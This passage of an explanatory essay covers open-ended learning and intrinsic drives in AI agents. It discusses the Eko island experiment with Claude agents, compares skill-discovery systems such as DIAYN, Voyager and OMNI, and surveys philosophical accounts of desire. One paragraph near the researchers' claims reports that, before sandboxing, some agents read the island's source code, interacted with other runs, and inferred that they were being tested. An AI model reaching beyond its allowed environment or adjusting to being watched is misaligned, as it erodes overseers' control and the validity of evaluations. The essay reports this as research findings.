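The researchers tested whether the agents had learned anything by giving them four goals they had not prepared for. Each agent had one hour per goal on a fresh island. Thirteen new agents, with the same model but empty memory files, attempted the same goals.

| Goal | New agents | Agents with 30 hours' experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 |
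| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 3.5 on average | 10.3 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing any platform | more than half failed | 3 of 13 failed |
| Build the tallest single column | similar scores | similar scores |

Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, so an agent that builds a third must know how to make more cubes with the rock. A new agent can discover this within the hour. One built two towers, said this was the maximum, and then explored things it had not tried. It fetched the rock, noticed an extra cube nearby, worked out where the cube had come from, and eventually completed five towers.

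Experience gave no advantage in building the tallest column, perhaps because an hour is long enough to learn what that goal requires. Experience even seems to have hurt some agents, as two experienced ones built columns of only four blocks, fewer than any new agent.

Cloos and colleagues then deleted every mention of one technique or belief from the memory files of three experienced agents. They ran the original and edited versions five times on each goal. Without the rock technique in its files, agent 2 built an average of two towers instead of six, while its scores on the other goals did not change. Agent 7 had wrongly written in its notes that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that throwing was better. Without this belief, it built significantly taller columns.

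Unlike Voyager, Eko has no judge to approve what it stores, so its notes can include mistakes that it later relies on. Correct knowledge can also hurt its performance. Agent 1 knew a special technique for throwing blocks onto the Spire. When the researchers deleted that knowledge, the agent took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block there, but it got more objects onto the Spire when climbing was allowed. It had apparently gone back to carrying them up, which was slower but more reliable.

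These edits are good evidence that the notes contain usable skills, although the researchers tested only three agents, which they selected themselves. The experiment did not include agents that spent thirty hours on assigned practice or followed a curriculum like Voyager's, so it shows that self-chosen activity taught the agents something useful, but not that it taught them more than well-chosen tasks would have.

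### A throw the designers did not know about

Agent 1's special throw surprised the researchers. From the ground, even the hardest upward throw falls just short of the top of the Spire. But if the agent throws a block while rising in a jump, the block goes much higher. OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, had written the island's code from a general description and had added a rule that the researchers never asked for. The velocity of a thrown object is

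v = s·d + 6·u + 0.35·b

where s is the chosen speed, d is the direction of the throw, u points straight up, and b is the velocity of the agent's body. The last term is the one Codex added.

Agent 1 found the effect in its sixth hour. Its best standing throw reached 19.55 units. When it threw 0.2 seconds into a jump, the block reached 32.24, about six units higher than the agent had predicted. The agent suspected that the block was picking up some of its body's upward speed, and tested this by throwing on the way down. If jumping helped only by raising the starting point, the block should still go higher than 19.55, but if the block also picked up the body's speed, the fall would reduce its height. The block reached only 16.27, which was consistent with the agent's suspicion.

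The throw was informative because the two explanations predicted different results. A reward for information gain would favour such a test, but Eko's software calculates no such reward, and the agent came up with the test by reasoning in English.

Six of the thirteen agents discovered the effect and tested it in a similar way. They probably already knew the idea, since any physics textbook explains that a thrown object keeps the thrower's motion, but they had to find out that it applied on this island. Cloos and colleagues chose agent 1's experiment as a showcase, and they also report weaker reasoning. One agent decided that the ring flew further because its shape was aerodynamic, although the simulation has no aerodynamics.

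### Where does the drive come from?

Cloos told Wright that the team wanted as few constraints as possible. Yet telling an agent that it is curious and easily bored comes close to telling it to explore. The researchers therefore ran five more agents without SOUL.md. To the system prompt, they added only the location of the agent's folder and instructions for reaching the island. Over thirty hours, they saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

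This makes it unlikely that the description of Eko's character caused most of the behaviour. But the software still prompted these agents to keep going, and the memory files still included instructions on how to use them. The instructions in the knowledge file were to separate verified facts from hypotheses and to note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis, which gives an agent that follows them a reason to run experiments.

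The automatic messages also make it less clear that Eko has a drive of its own. Unlike an animal at play, which carries on without being told to, Opus often ended its turn as if it had finished. The model chose what to do, but it kept going largely because the software prompted it to.

Changing the model made a much larger difference than removing SOUL.md. Five agents using Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi Code with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 received the full instructions, including SOUL.md. Both groups took up far fewer kinds of activity than the Claude agents. Only one Codex agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded laying out a pattern on the ground. The Codex agents also spent more time resting or working on their files. A language model searched the records for playful episodes and found an average of 38 per Claude agent, 22 per Kimi agent and 15 per Codex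 agent.

All of these agents had read that they were curious and easily bored, so the description was not enough to produce the variety seen in the Claude agents. The Claude agents apparently didn't need the description either. The difference most likely comes from the models themselves, although each model also came with its own coding assistant, whose built-in instructions may have contributed.

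*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) also found large differences between models. Szeider ran six models three times each and told them they had no external task and could do what they wanted. They could only write notes and send messages to a human operator. GPT-5 and o3 gave themselves projects in every run, such as designing an algorithm inspired by ants. Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised about its own nature every time. Other models experimented on themselves in some runs, and one tried to predict its own next action and got it wrong. Szeider thinks these patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design.

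In his study, the OpenAI models were the ones that built things, while on the island Claude was. He used older versions of both, so the studies don't contradict each other. But an agent that can only write notes has little to explore except ideas and itself, and the same model might well behave differently if it had blocks to stack.

### When the prompt matters more

Weaker models seem to depend more on their instructions. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, tools for reading and writing files and told it to set its own tasks. It did not explore the files around it unless the prompt encouraged this, and even then it often got stuck rereading the same ones. It also repeated tasks when it failed to record that it had done them.

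When it chose its own tasks, the model wrote a calculator, a password generator, a prime number checker, a leap year checker and several programs for recognising square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues note that such exercises are common in training data. The model solved these tasks well, but it had probably never learned how to choose tasks. The researchers suggest training models directly to explore and to select tasks that build towards larger goals. Their informal observations show that an explicit instruction to be curious can produce very little exploration.

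*TerraLingua* (2026) compares prompts more systematically. It describes a grid world in which twenty language-model agents start with limited energy. They have to find food, can reproduce, and live for at most 100 steps. They can also create artifacts, which are texts that stay in the world for others to read and change. All the agents used the same 32-billion-parameter model, a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

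The researchers varied the last part of the system prompt. The minimal version told agents they had no set goal and could choose their own, such as exploring, surviving, cooperating or fighting. The creative version told them they were driven by a desire to create and innovate. A third group received only the rules of the world. The table shows averages over five runs of up to 3,000 steps.

| Ending of the prompt | How long the population lasted (steps) | Artifacts per agent |
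|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Free to choose goals | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Driven to create | 108 | 9.6 |

When agents were told they were free to choose, each made more than twice as many artifacts. The creative prompt nearly doubled that number again, but those agents neglected food and hardly reproduced, so the population died out around the end of the original agents' lifespans. *TerraLingua* concludes that motivation has to balance creativity against survival.

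The creative prompt did not make the artifacts more original. A language model rated each artifact's novelty against earlier ones in the same run, and only about 0.2% scored highly under either the creative or the minimal prompt. Most were slight variations with no novelty. The creative agents wrote somewhat more complex text, but they mostly responded to the instruction to create by making more artifacts.

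Even the group that received only the rules kept making artifacts, but its prompt still contained suggestions. It described the agents as autonomous living beings, listed creating artifacts among the available actions, and gave each agent personality traits, such as how curious or dominant it was.

Prompts had a stronger effect in this world than SOUL.md had on the island. This may be partly because Opus 4.7 is a much more capable model. The creative prompt also specifies what to pursue, whereas SOUL.md describes a character who likes exploring. The two studies also measured different outcomes, since an agent on the island could take up the same range of activities while spending much less time on some of them.

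### How much of this is play?

Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the agents' activities on the island, and a newer model, Claude Opus 5, rated how strongly each episode showed the four signs of play. It scored agents using Opus 4.7 about five times as high on each sign as agents using Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model. The researchers hid the agents' model names from Opus 5 and told it to count only physical activity, not talk.

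These precautions help, but each agent's score is the sum of its episode ratings, so a busier agent can score higher without being more playful in any one episode. Szeider also found that models have consistent biases in rating such behaviour, and that these differ between models, so another judge might have given different scores. The tests of learning are more convincing because they use simple measures, such as the number of towers or the height of a column.

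Make-believe is particularly hard to judge because it depends heavily on what the agent writes. Four blocks in a diamond are a memorial only because the agent describes them as one. Language models have learned from vast numbers of human stories, including many about castaways and monuments, and Eko's prompt introduces it as "a being living in your world". Some of its most excited language has a simpler source in SOUL.md, which allows the agent to swear and suggests "holy shit" as an example. Agent 10 wrote this phrase in capitals when its juggling first seemed to work.

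Cloos and colleagues reply that the agents can't just have been replaying memorised examples, because the island was new to them and they learned things there that later improved their performance. This answers the objection well, but it doesn't explain why the agents chose those activities. Basketball and bowling surely came from human text, and names such as "Spire" and "Peak" may have suggested that those places were worth climbing. Researchers could test the effect of the names by replacing them with arbitrary ones and seeing whether the agents still tried to reach the highest platform.

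Some agents also settled into a single kind of activity. Agent 12 spent most of its thirty hours arranging the same cubes into pictures, usually a new one each hour. It checked its list of earlier pictures and made something not yet on it, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat. This is uncomfortably close to OMNI's example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware, although here a language model chose the arrangements. Agent 9 also spent most of its second fifteen hours on patterns, including several constellations.

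Agent 12 had a further reason to stay on the ground. It had recorded in its notes, as "verified", that jumping barely lifted it, and had added a warning not to waste time on climbing. Other agents climbed by combining a jump with a move, but agent 12 never discovered this and never reached a platform. OMNI regularly retests its agent on every task, and MAGELLAN always chooses some goals at random, so both can return to a goal that once seemed hopeless. Eko does so only if the model decides to retest what it wrote in its notes.

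### What the researchers claim

Cloos and colleagues claim that their agents' behaviour meets recognised criteria for play and that the agents learn from it. They leave open whether the agents enjoy it, and they do not identify what inside the model produces the behaviour or how it arose. Isola, one of the researchers, told Wright that Eko seemed to him like "an alien animal".

They suggest that developers could make models more playful, perhaps by drawing on research into intrinsic rewards, and that agents could have a period of play before their assigned work, as people do in childhood. Agents could also share notes, so that one agent's experience might correct another's false belief.

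The researchers also warn that self-direction can conflict with following instructions and could weaken oversight of agents. They argue that an agent should explore freely only where it is safe and monitored, and should follow instructions strictly elsewhere. Their early runs illustrate the problem. Before they sealed each agent off from the rest of the computer, some agents read the code that defined the island, and some found other runs and began interacting with them. Others worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing.

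## How the drives differ: what counts as a new skill and who decides

One can compare these systems as mechanisms without deciding whether any of them wants anything. The table compares six of them on five questions.

| System | What selects the next activity? | What judges success? | What changes as a result? | What prior knowledge goes in? | What makes growth stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | A random draw from a fixed list of codes | A discriminator that guesses the code from the state | Network weights | The designer's choice of what the discriminator sees | The number of codes, which caps the reward |
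| Voyager | GPT-4, prompted for a new and feasible task | A second GPT-4 instance | A library of programs and a list of tasks | GPT-4's knowledge of Minecraft and programming, plus ready-made functions | Tasks that GPT-4 can't program or the judge can't check |
| OMNI | Measured learning progress, filtered by a language model | The game, or code that a language model wrote | Network weights | A language model's sense of what is redundant, usually with a list of tasks | No change in success on any interesting task |
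| OMNI-EPIC | A language model that proposes tasks and another that can reject them | Code that a language model wrote | An archive of tasks and the weights of a policy for each | Language models' knowledge of code, physics and human interests | The robot's abilities, or proposals that repeat |
| MAGELLAN | Predicted learning progress, with some random choice | The rules of the text world | Weights of the agent and its estimator | What a small language model learned from text | No predicted progress on any goal |
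| Eko | A language model, prompted to keep going | The same model, reading the results | Notes and saved programs | The model's general knowledge | Habit, or a false note that rules something out |

Five of the six systems contain a language model, but in MAGELLAN nobody asks its opinion of the tasks.

The last column matters most for open-ended learning. A designer can work out DIAYN's limit from its formula before training begins, but nobody can calculate in advance where Voyager or Eko will stop, because that depends on what the model proposes and which mistakes it stores.

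### Nine ways to collect wood

DIAYN's drive rests on the mutual information between codes and states, which one can also write as

I(S; Z) = Σ p(s, z) log [ p(s, z) / (p(s) p(z)) ]

Only probabilities appear in this sum. Suppose someone renames every state by a rule f that never gives two states the same name. Each new name has exactly the probability of the old one, so no term changes and

I(f(S); Z) = I(S; Z)

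The same holds for continuous quantities such as a robot's position, and *Estimating Mutual Information* gives a short proof. Stretching a region lowers the probability density there, but it lowers the numerator and denominator of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* that once an agent's skills are distinguishable, this objective gives it no reason to cover more ground or attempt anything harder. In one of their tests, a simulated robot arm trained with DIAYN learned to move its gripper in various directions but ignored a nearby object that it could push.

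A cleaner example comes from the tasks that Zhang and colleagues called boring in OMNI, such as "collect N wood" for N from 2 to 10. Suppose an agent has nine codes, uses them equally often, and reliably ends an episode with a different amount of wood for each. An observer who counts the wood then knows the code for certain, so

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S) = log₂ 9 − 0 ≈ 3.17 bits

Now suppose the nine codes lead to nine different kinds of result, such as a table, a stone pickaxe and a piece of coal. The mutual information is again log₂ 9, because the formula gives the same value under any one-to-one renaming of the results, such as replacing "2 wood" with "table", "3 wood" with "stone pickaxe" and so on.

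Once the agent can collect wood, OMNI's language model should mark all nine quantities as boring, so the agent will hardly ever practise them. Without "collect wood" on the list, the model would probably keep one of the nine and reject the rest.

If the agent picks up one log too many half the time, an observer who counts five logs can't tell whether it was aiming for four or five, and the mutual information falls to about 2.28 bits. An extra log wouldn't make a table and a pickaxe harder to tell apart, so the varied set now scores higher on the objective. But this advantage disappears as the agent becomes more precise, and it doesn't depend on what tables and pickaxes are for.

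The language model isn't entirely right either. Zhang and colleagues point out that players in Crafter often have to complete a basic task several times before they can do a harder one, so an agent that only fetches one log gets stuck. Another log is worth fetching if the agent can make something with it. Mutual information doesn't measure that usefulness. A language model has at least been trained on text about what people make from wood, although OMNI's prompt steered it towards dismissing differences in quantity.

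### How the state description brings meaning in

The argument so far assumed a rule f that maps every state to a different value. A designer can also choose an f that maps several states to the same value. Eysenbach and colleagues allow for this in DIAYN by giving the discriminator f(s) instead of s. For the ant, for example, they gave it only the centre of mass.

Suppose f records which kinds of item the agent has gained but not how many. All nine wood-collecting skills then give the same value of f, so the discriminator can do no better than chance and the mutual information drops from 3.17 bits to zero. The nine varied skills keep their full 3.17 bits. A DIAYN agent with this discriminator would get no reward for collecting different amounts of wood, which is close to the language model's assessment. The designer decided that quantity doesn't matter and built that decision into the state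 description.

Methods that reward distance similarly require researchers to decide how to measure it. In METRA, Park and colleagues chose the number of steps between states, and they note that the choice of distance determines which behaviours an agent prioritises learning. The controllability-aware method uses a different distance, roughly −log p(s′ | s), where p is how likely the agent's current skills are to produce the change from state s to state s′. In natural logarithms, a change that happens half the time has a length of 0.69, and one that happens once in a thousand tries has a length of 6.9. The agent therefore gets less reward for moving the gripper as that movement becomes routine. In the test with the robot arm, this was enough to make the agent start pushing the object.

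Each distance also misses some skills. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) points out that METRA's total reward depends only on how the end of a movement differs from its start, so a repetitive movement that returns to where it began earns nothing. A full cycle of Eko's juggling would therefore earn no reward, because the blocks end up back in its hands.

Rho and colleagues went furthest in bringing meaning into such a formula. With a suitable prompt, their robot arm learned skills that moved only a banana and a can of meat, the two edible objects of the four in front of it. Positions and joint angles don't include edibility, so the language model supplied that distinction. The formula rewarded the arm for making its skills differ.

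In practice, the two kinds of drive differ in degree, since both depend on someone's judgement of which differences matter. DIAYN's designer makes that judgement once, for all states, before training, while OMNI's language model makes it repeatedly, one task at a time, using a list of what the agent can already do. A fixed description that ignores quantity hides the difference between one log and the several that a tool requires, whereas a language model could make an exception for the last log needed.

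In *Agent-centric learning*, Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) see empowerment's dependence on state descriptions as a weakness, because an agent may specialise in the quirks of the description someone gave it. They propose applying empowerment to the agent's own library of programs instead, much as Dai and colleagues did with concepts.

This moves the problem inside the agent but doesn't solve it. Nine libraries that differ only in how much wood one program collects can be told apart perfectly, so another criterion is still needed to decide whether they count as different. For this kind of reason, Zhou and colleagues add a filter that lets the agent consider keeping a new program only after it has proved useful in a task.

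### Open-endedness relative to an observer

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as aircraft designs, research papers or trained policies. The observer studies them in order and uses the first t artifacts to predict a later artifact T, with error ℓ(t, T). The system is open-ended for that observer if the sequence is both novel and learnable.

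It is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

where E denotes an average over chance. An observer who stopped learning today would always have something harder to predict ahead. It is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

so that seeing more of the sequence always improves the prediction.

A television showing static isn't novel, because the observer soon learns the distribution of the noise, and after that nothing gets harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new kinds of noise stays novel but isn't learnable, because watching the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer's abilities. In Hughes and colleagues' example, a series of aircraft designs is open-ended for an engineering student, but not for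 a mouse, which can't learn from the designs, or for an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace, who finds nothing new in them.

The definition by Hughes and colleagues represents interestingness through the choice of ℓ rather than a separate symbol, since the observer decides which features of an artifact are worth predicting. They add that the observer must fix ℓ without knowing anything about the system.

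Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness up to a time limit, because no experiment can confirm that a condition holds for every future artifact. AdA, an agent trained on billions of task variants in a 3D world, kept producing novelty for about a month of training and then levelled off. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts a similar definition but places many current systems, including language models with added memory, on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents.

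DIAYN is open-ended for a while at most. Early in training, the half-cheetah's flips may well surprise a person watching. Once training settles, every episode shows one of the same N behaviours, so anyone who can remember them sees nothing new. The discriminator roughly fits what Hughes and colleagues call a proxy observer, an observer whose feedback guides the system, although it predicts codes rather than future behaviour. But the agent is rewarded for making its code easy for the discriminator to predict, which favours learnability at the expense of novelty.

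Whether Voyager qualifies as open-ended depends much more on the observer. If its stored programs are the artifacts, someone who has never played Minecraft will find a program for smelting iron harder to predict than one for cutting wood, and the early recipes will help them guess the later ones. An expert already knows the whole sequence, and GPT-4 is close to being such an expert. Hughes and colleagues argue that a language model trained on fixed data can't be open-ended for an observer who can model that data. They allow that it might escape this limit by recombining ideas in its prompt, given some external check on what is valid. Minecraft provides such a check, but only for things already in the game.

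OMNI's language model is closer to what Hughes and colleagues have in mind, a proxy observer that steers the system towards what people would find new. In Crafter, however, it steers the system through a fixed list of 1,128 tasks, so the novelty must eventually run out. OMNI also uses "learnable" to describe the agent's progress at a task, while their definition uses it to describe the observer's progress at predicting the system. An agent can keep progressing when the observer doesn't, as when a Go program keeps improving after its style has become too strange for an average player to learn from.

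The definition handles the wood-collecting tasks well. An observer who has seen the agent learn to collect two logs, then three, up to nine, will easily predict the tenth. An information measure can therefore identify a trivial task if it compares the task with a history of earlier ones. Can such a measure do everything the model of interestingness does?

### Could an information measure replace the model's judgement?

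Hughes and colleagues also state their definition in terms of compression, and conjecture that the two versions are equivalent under suitable conditions. In the compression version, a system is novel if an observer who has stopped learning needs more bits to describe later artifacts, and learnable if a longer history shortens the descriptions.

A language model can do the compressing, because a text to which it gives probability p can take as little as −log₂ p bits. This suggests a formula for how new a task x is, given a history h of earlier tasks:

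novelty(x | h) = −log₂ p(x | h)

If the task history runs from "collect 2 wood" to "collect 9 wood", a model might give "collect 10 wood" a probability of one half and "place table" one in a thousand. The tasks then score 1 bit and about 10 bits for novelty, which matches the order OMNI's filter would give. But Zhang and colleagues cite "fish chicken pick up rainbow" as an example of a nonsense task, and a model might give that a probability of one in a trillion, or about 40 bits. Ranking tasks by novelty alone therefore puts nonsense first, just as rewarding surprise alone leads an agent to watch static.

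A further quantity could rule out the nonsense. Let y be what people go on to write about or do after a task like x. Then

value(x | h) = log₂ p(y | h, x) − log₂ p(y | h)

measures how much knowing about x helps to predict y. Averaged over x and y, it is the mutual information between them, given the history. Placing a table makes a whole series of later tools more likely. A tenth log hardly changes what comes next, and the nonsense task probably doesn't either.

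So the judgement can in principle be rewritten as a formula, but the formula would need a fixed body of text and a fixed model, because changing either changes the scores. It would also need probabilities for tasks rather than wordings, so the software would have to add up the probabilities of all the ways of saying "collect wood", including "gather wood". These probabilities also have to be accurate, and Elmoznino and colleagues warned that those of general-purpose models often aren't.

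The hardest requirement is a rule for which details count. Hughes and colleagues allow the compression to lose information, as long as the observer can reconstruct each artifact to within a set tolerance. If the tolerance ignores quantities, "collect 10 wood" is compressed to "collect wood" and no longer counts as new. But whoever sets the tolerance is then deciding which details count, a judgement the formula was supposed to replace.

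Hughes and colleagues mention that novelty would depend less on the observer if observers' predictions came to approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable pattern and favours the simple ones. Such observers would eventually agree on which systems are open-ended. Their judgements would no longer depend on any particular library of human text, but they would also lose the human taste that made the text attractive.

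To reduce judgements of interestingness to an information measure, a formula would have to reproduce them without having been fitted to them. If a judge calls a task interesting with probability p, one can always report −log₂ p bits instead, but that only changes the units. Researchers could test a formula by computing its scores for a few hundred tasks, including repeats, synonyms and nonsense, then asking people and language models separately which tasks are interesting. If the formula predicted both sets of answers, the model's judgement would look much more like an information measure that nobody had written down.

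Even then, the formula would leave out whether a task is worth doing. Making a table might score highly because it leads to useful tools or because players mention it often, and the probabilities don't show which. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system could keep producing obscure theorems or useless proteins, and an observer might find every one novel and learnable. A prompt can at least include a question about usefulness, though the answer may not be good. The formula would also undervalue a task that nobody has written about, even if one particular robot would learn a great deal from it.

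### How each kind of drive fails

The table sets out the typical failures of each kind of drive, with an observation that would reveal each one.

| Failure | Kind of drive | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial distinctions | Information-theoretic | The reward is near its ceiling, but the mutual information collapses when researchers merge states that differ only in detail |
| Estimator limits | Information-theoretic | A new, larger discriminator trained on the same behaviour separates skills that the old one confused |
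| Borrowed taste | Language model | The agent keeps pursuing diamonds in a world where diamonds have no use |
| Invented goals | Language model | The agent attempts, or records as done, something that the world's rules don't allow |
| False notes | Language model | Performance improves when researchers delete the note |

Rho and colleagues observe that neural networks easily pick up tiny numerical differences, so a sensitive discriminator lets skills stay almost identical. But a discriminator that isn't sensitive enough gives no reward for real differences it fails to detect.

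There is also a mathematical limit on estimating mutual information, but it is less relevant to DIAYN than it sounds. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) considers methods that use N samples to give a lower bound on the true mutual information, guaranteed with 99% confidence for any distribution. It proves that when N is at least 50, this bound will almost always be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats. The limit arises because an event with probability 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of never appearing in N samples, and a few such events can greatly change the true value.

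With a million samples, one can guarantee at most about 33 nats of information. Nine perfectly distinguishable skills need only 2.2 nats, so the theorem doesn't explain why DIAYN struggles with images. It becomes an obstacle when the amount of information is huge, as it might be for an agent with very rich codes. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the information, as *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) also emphasises, so guaranteeing 200 bits would take around 10²⁹ samples. McAllester and Stratos add that estimates without a guarantee can still be useful.

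Borrowed taste is harder to detect than a trivial distinction, because in a familiar world it looks like good judgement. Diamonds are useful in Minecraft, so pursuing them reveals little about whether the agent is responding to its own world or to what people have written about the game. To tell which, researchers have to change the world, as Yu and Lu did with Minecraft's recipes, and then give the agent time to discover the change, since a person would also start by looking for diamonds.

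Invented goals are easy to catch when the environment makes them impossible to achieve, as Minecraft did with the acacia axe that Wang and colleagues describe. The same mistake would be more dangerous in a setting without strict recipes, where a language-model judge might accept a plausible description of something that never happened.

False notes can last much longer. *Is this machine playing?* reports that Eko's memory files grew steadily and the agents rarely deleted anything, so a mistaken entry could keep affecting an agent's behavior for the rest of its run. Deleting a belief and retesting the agent shows whether the belief does harm, but someone has to suspect it first. Because different agents recorded different false beliefs, comparing the notes of agents on identical islands may help find beliefs to test, starting with claims that the other agents' notes contradict.

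## Whether these agents want to become more competent

All six systems in the comparison have a drive in the technical sense, because something in each of them keeps selecting activities without an outside task, but this doesn't settle whether any of them wants anything. In *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, Butlin (2017) sharply distinguishes desires from basic drives such as the drive for food. If hunger is not a desire, a machine could have a drive toward mastery without wanting anything.

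An agent that wants a stone shovel could learn a great deal on the way to making one without caring about its own ability. Similarly, a climber who wants to stand on a particular summit and a climber who wants to climb better will both practise, but a helicopter ride to the top would satisfy only the first.

### Three accounts of desire

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will usually make herself some, find the thought of it pleasant, keep coming back to the idea and judge it a good one. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects makes her state a desire.

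On the most widely held account, the dispositional one, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The account includes belief because a woman who stutters is disposed to act in ways that produce a stutter, but doesn't want to stutter. The definition still fits some people who don't want the outcome. Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and whose nerves then make her serve that way.

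Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, discusses another such case, Warren Quinn's "Radioman". Radioman is disposed to turn on any radio he comes across, but he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for doing it. Most people would hesitate to say that he wants the radios on. A functionalist can deny that he does by defining a desire as an internal state that plays enough of the roles desires usually play, such as causing action, directing attention, giving pleasure and making things seem good. Radioman's state only causes action.

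Interpretationists, including Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, attribute desires based on an agent's whole pattern of behaviour rather than a state inside it. On their view, a system has certain desires if an observer can make good sense of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with those desires. Thermometers could meet this condition, so Dennett adds that the interpretation must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, *AI Wellbeing*, 2025).

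Timothy Schroeder, later with Nomy Arpaly, proposed a reward-based theory that draws on neuroscience. To desire something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, and a reward, in their technical sense, is whatever triggers a particular kind of learning. The brain keeps comparing the reward it receives with the reward it expected:

learning signal = reward received − reward expected

In their example, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, steps back at the right moment and sees his partner smile. If his brain expected a reward of 0.2 and the smile is worth 1, the signal is 0.8, and Juan becomes more likely to take that step again. The smile probably counts as a reward because it shows approval, which he wants for its own sake. Once he fully expects the smile, the signal falls to zero, but he still wants approval. The desire is the lasting arrangement that makes approval count as a reward. Pober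 compares it to a light bulb, which is still there when it is switched off, just as people still have desires while they sleep.

This theory handles Radioman because it doesn't count a bare disposition to act as a desire. But it implies that a creature could want sunny days without enjoying them or being disposed to do anything about them, as long as sunshine drove the right sort of learning. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Three Faces of Desire* also objects that Schroeder conflates two meanings of "reward". In ordinary life, a reward is something a person deserves or has worked for, and it changes behaviour because the person expects more of the same. In the technical sense, a reward is anything that reinforces. The objection is especially relevant to machines, because a programmer can call any number a reward.

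Pober accepts the general approach but thinks that Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong half of the comparison, and he identifies desire with expected reward instead. In his example, Marge expects to hate frogs' legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. If a desire depends on what her brain would treat as a reward once she received it, she wanted frogs' legs all along. On Pober's account, she starts to want them only when her brain learns to expect something good.

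### Which of the systems want something, and what

The table applies the three accounts to four of the systems.

| System | Reward-based | Dispositional | Interpretationist |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | During training, a desire to be recognisable | The same desire at most, if very simple beliefs are enough | Probably none, because the formula already explains the behaviour |
| OMNI | A desire to complete the assigned task | The same desire, with the same condition | Probably none for interesting tasks, because simple arithmetic explains the choices |
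| Voyager | None in GPT-4, and a weak case for the whole system | A desire to complete each task, and probably to advance in Minecraft | A desire for better tools and rarer materials |
| Eko | None | Desires for particular achievements, such as reaching the Spire | Much the same, though the best interpretation varies between agents |

DIAYN is a good candidate on the reward-based theory, at least while it trains. States that reveal its code count as rewards and change what it does later. Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, because their training responds to how useful an output is for getting something else. He argues that systems that learn from labelled examples are not agents. That would make DIAYN's policy an agent but not its discriminator, which learns from labelled states.

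If DIAYN has a desire, it is to be recognisable, and an agent with that desire would be almost completely satisfied standing one pace from its starting point. The desire may also end with training. Pausing the program leaves in place the arrangement that produces the reward, so the desire could persist as it does in a sleeping person. Deleting the discriminator removes that arrangement, although the policy still performs its skills exactly as before.

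The dispositional account also seems to place the desire in the training process. If someone builds a wall across one skill's path, a policy still in training could find another place where the discriminator would recognise that skill, but a finished policy might just keep walking into the wall.

OMNI's policy earns reward for completing its tasks, whether or not they are interesting. The software that selects the tasks earns no reward for choosing well, so on the reward-based theory nothing in OMNI wants interesting tasks. SENSEI's reward, however, includes a learned score for interestingness. On the same theory, the SENSEI agent that stayed beside a locked chest wanted to be somewhere interesting, and staying there satisfied that want.

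Voyager's GPT-4 is a poor candidate for having this desire because nothing that happens in the game changes its weights. OpenAI had used rewards in training GPT-4, but on this theory a desire depends on how the system is currently arranged, and that training was over. One could argue that the system as a whole has the desire, since the judge's approval causes the software to save a program, which makes the same behaviour more likely later. But the software computes no expected reward, and it saves a program for any completed task, new or not, so any desire here would be to complete tasks rather than to become more competent.

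Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reach the more generous conclusion that language agents have desires on most leading theories. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town where each character has a written description and a memory in plain English. One character's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The character invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plans. The sentence stating the goal has a meaning and helps to cause this behaviour, which is hard to explain without it.

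By that reasoning, Voyager would want what its prompt sets as the goal, which is to discover and accomplish as many different things as possible and become the best Minecraft player in the world. Its pursuit of diamonds fits the last part best, since easier items would add just as much variety. That part also comes closest to wanting competence, although it is as much about outdoing other players as about improving.

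Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make another argument about Voyager, based on perfectionist theories of wellbeing. On these theories, a creature's life goes well when it develops the capacities that make it what it is. They argue that Voyager is designed to perfect its capacities, so on such a theory it could come to have significant wellbeing. This argument doesn't require Voyager to want anything. It relies on the growth of the skill library as evidence of growing capacity, but in Wang and colleagues' tests the library made Voyager faster and was rarely essential. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) is more cautious. It claims only that the technology exists to create key properties of systems with wellbeing, and takes no position on whether the technology can create such systems.

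### Goals that are not yet desires

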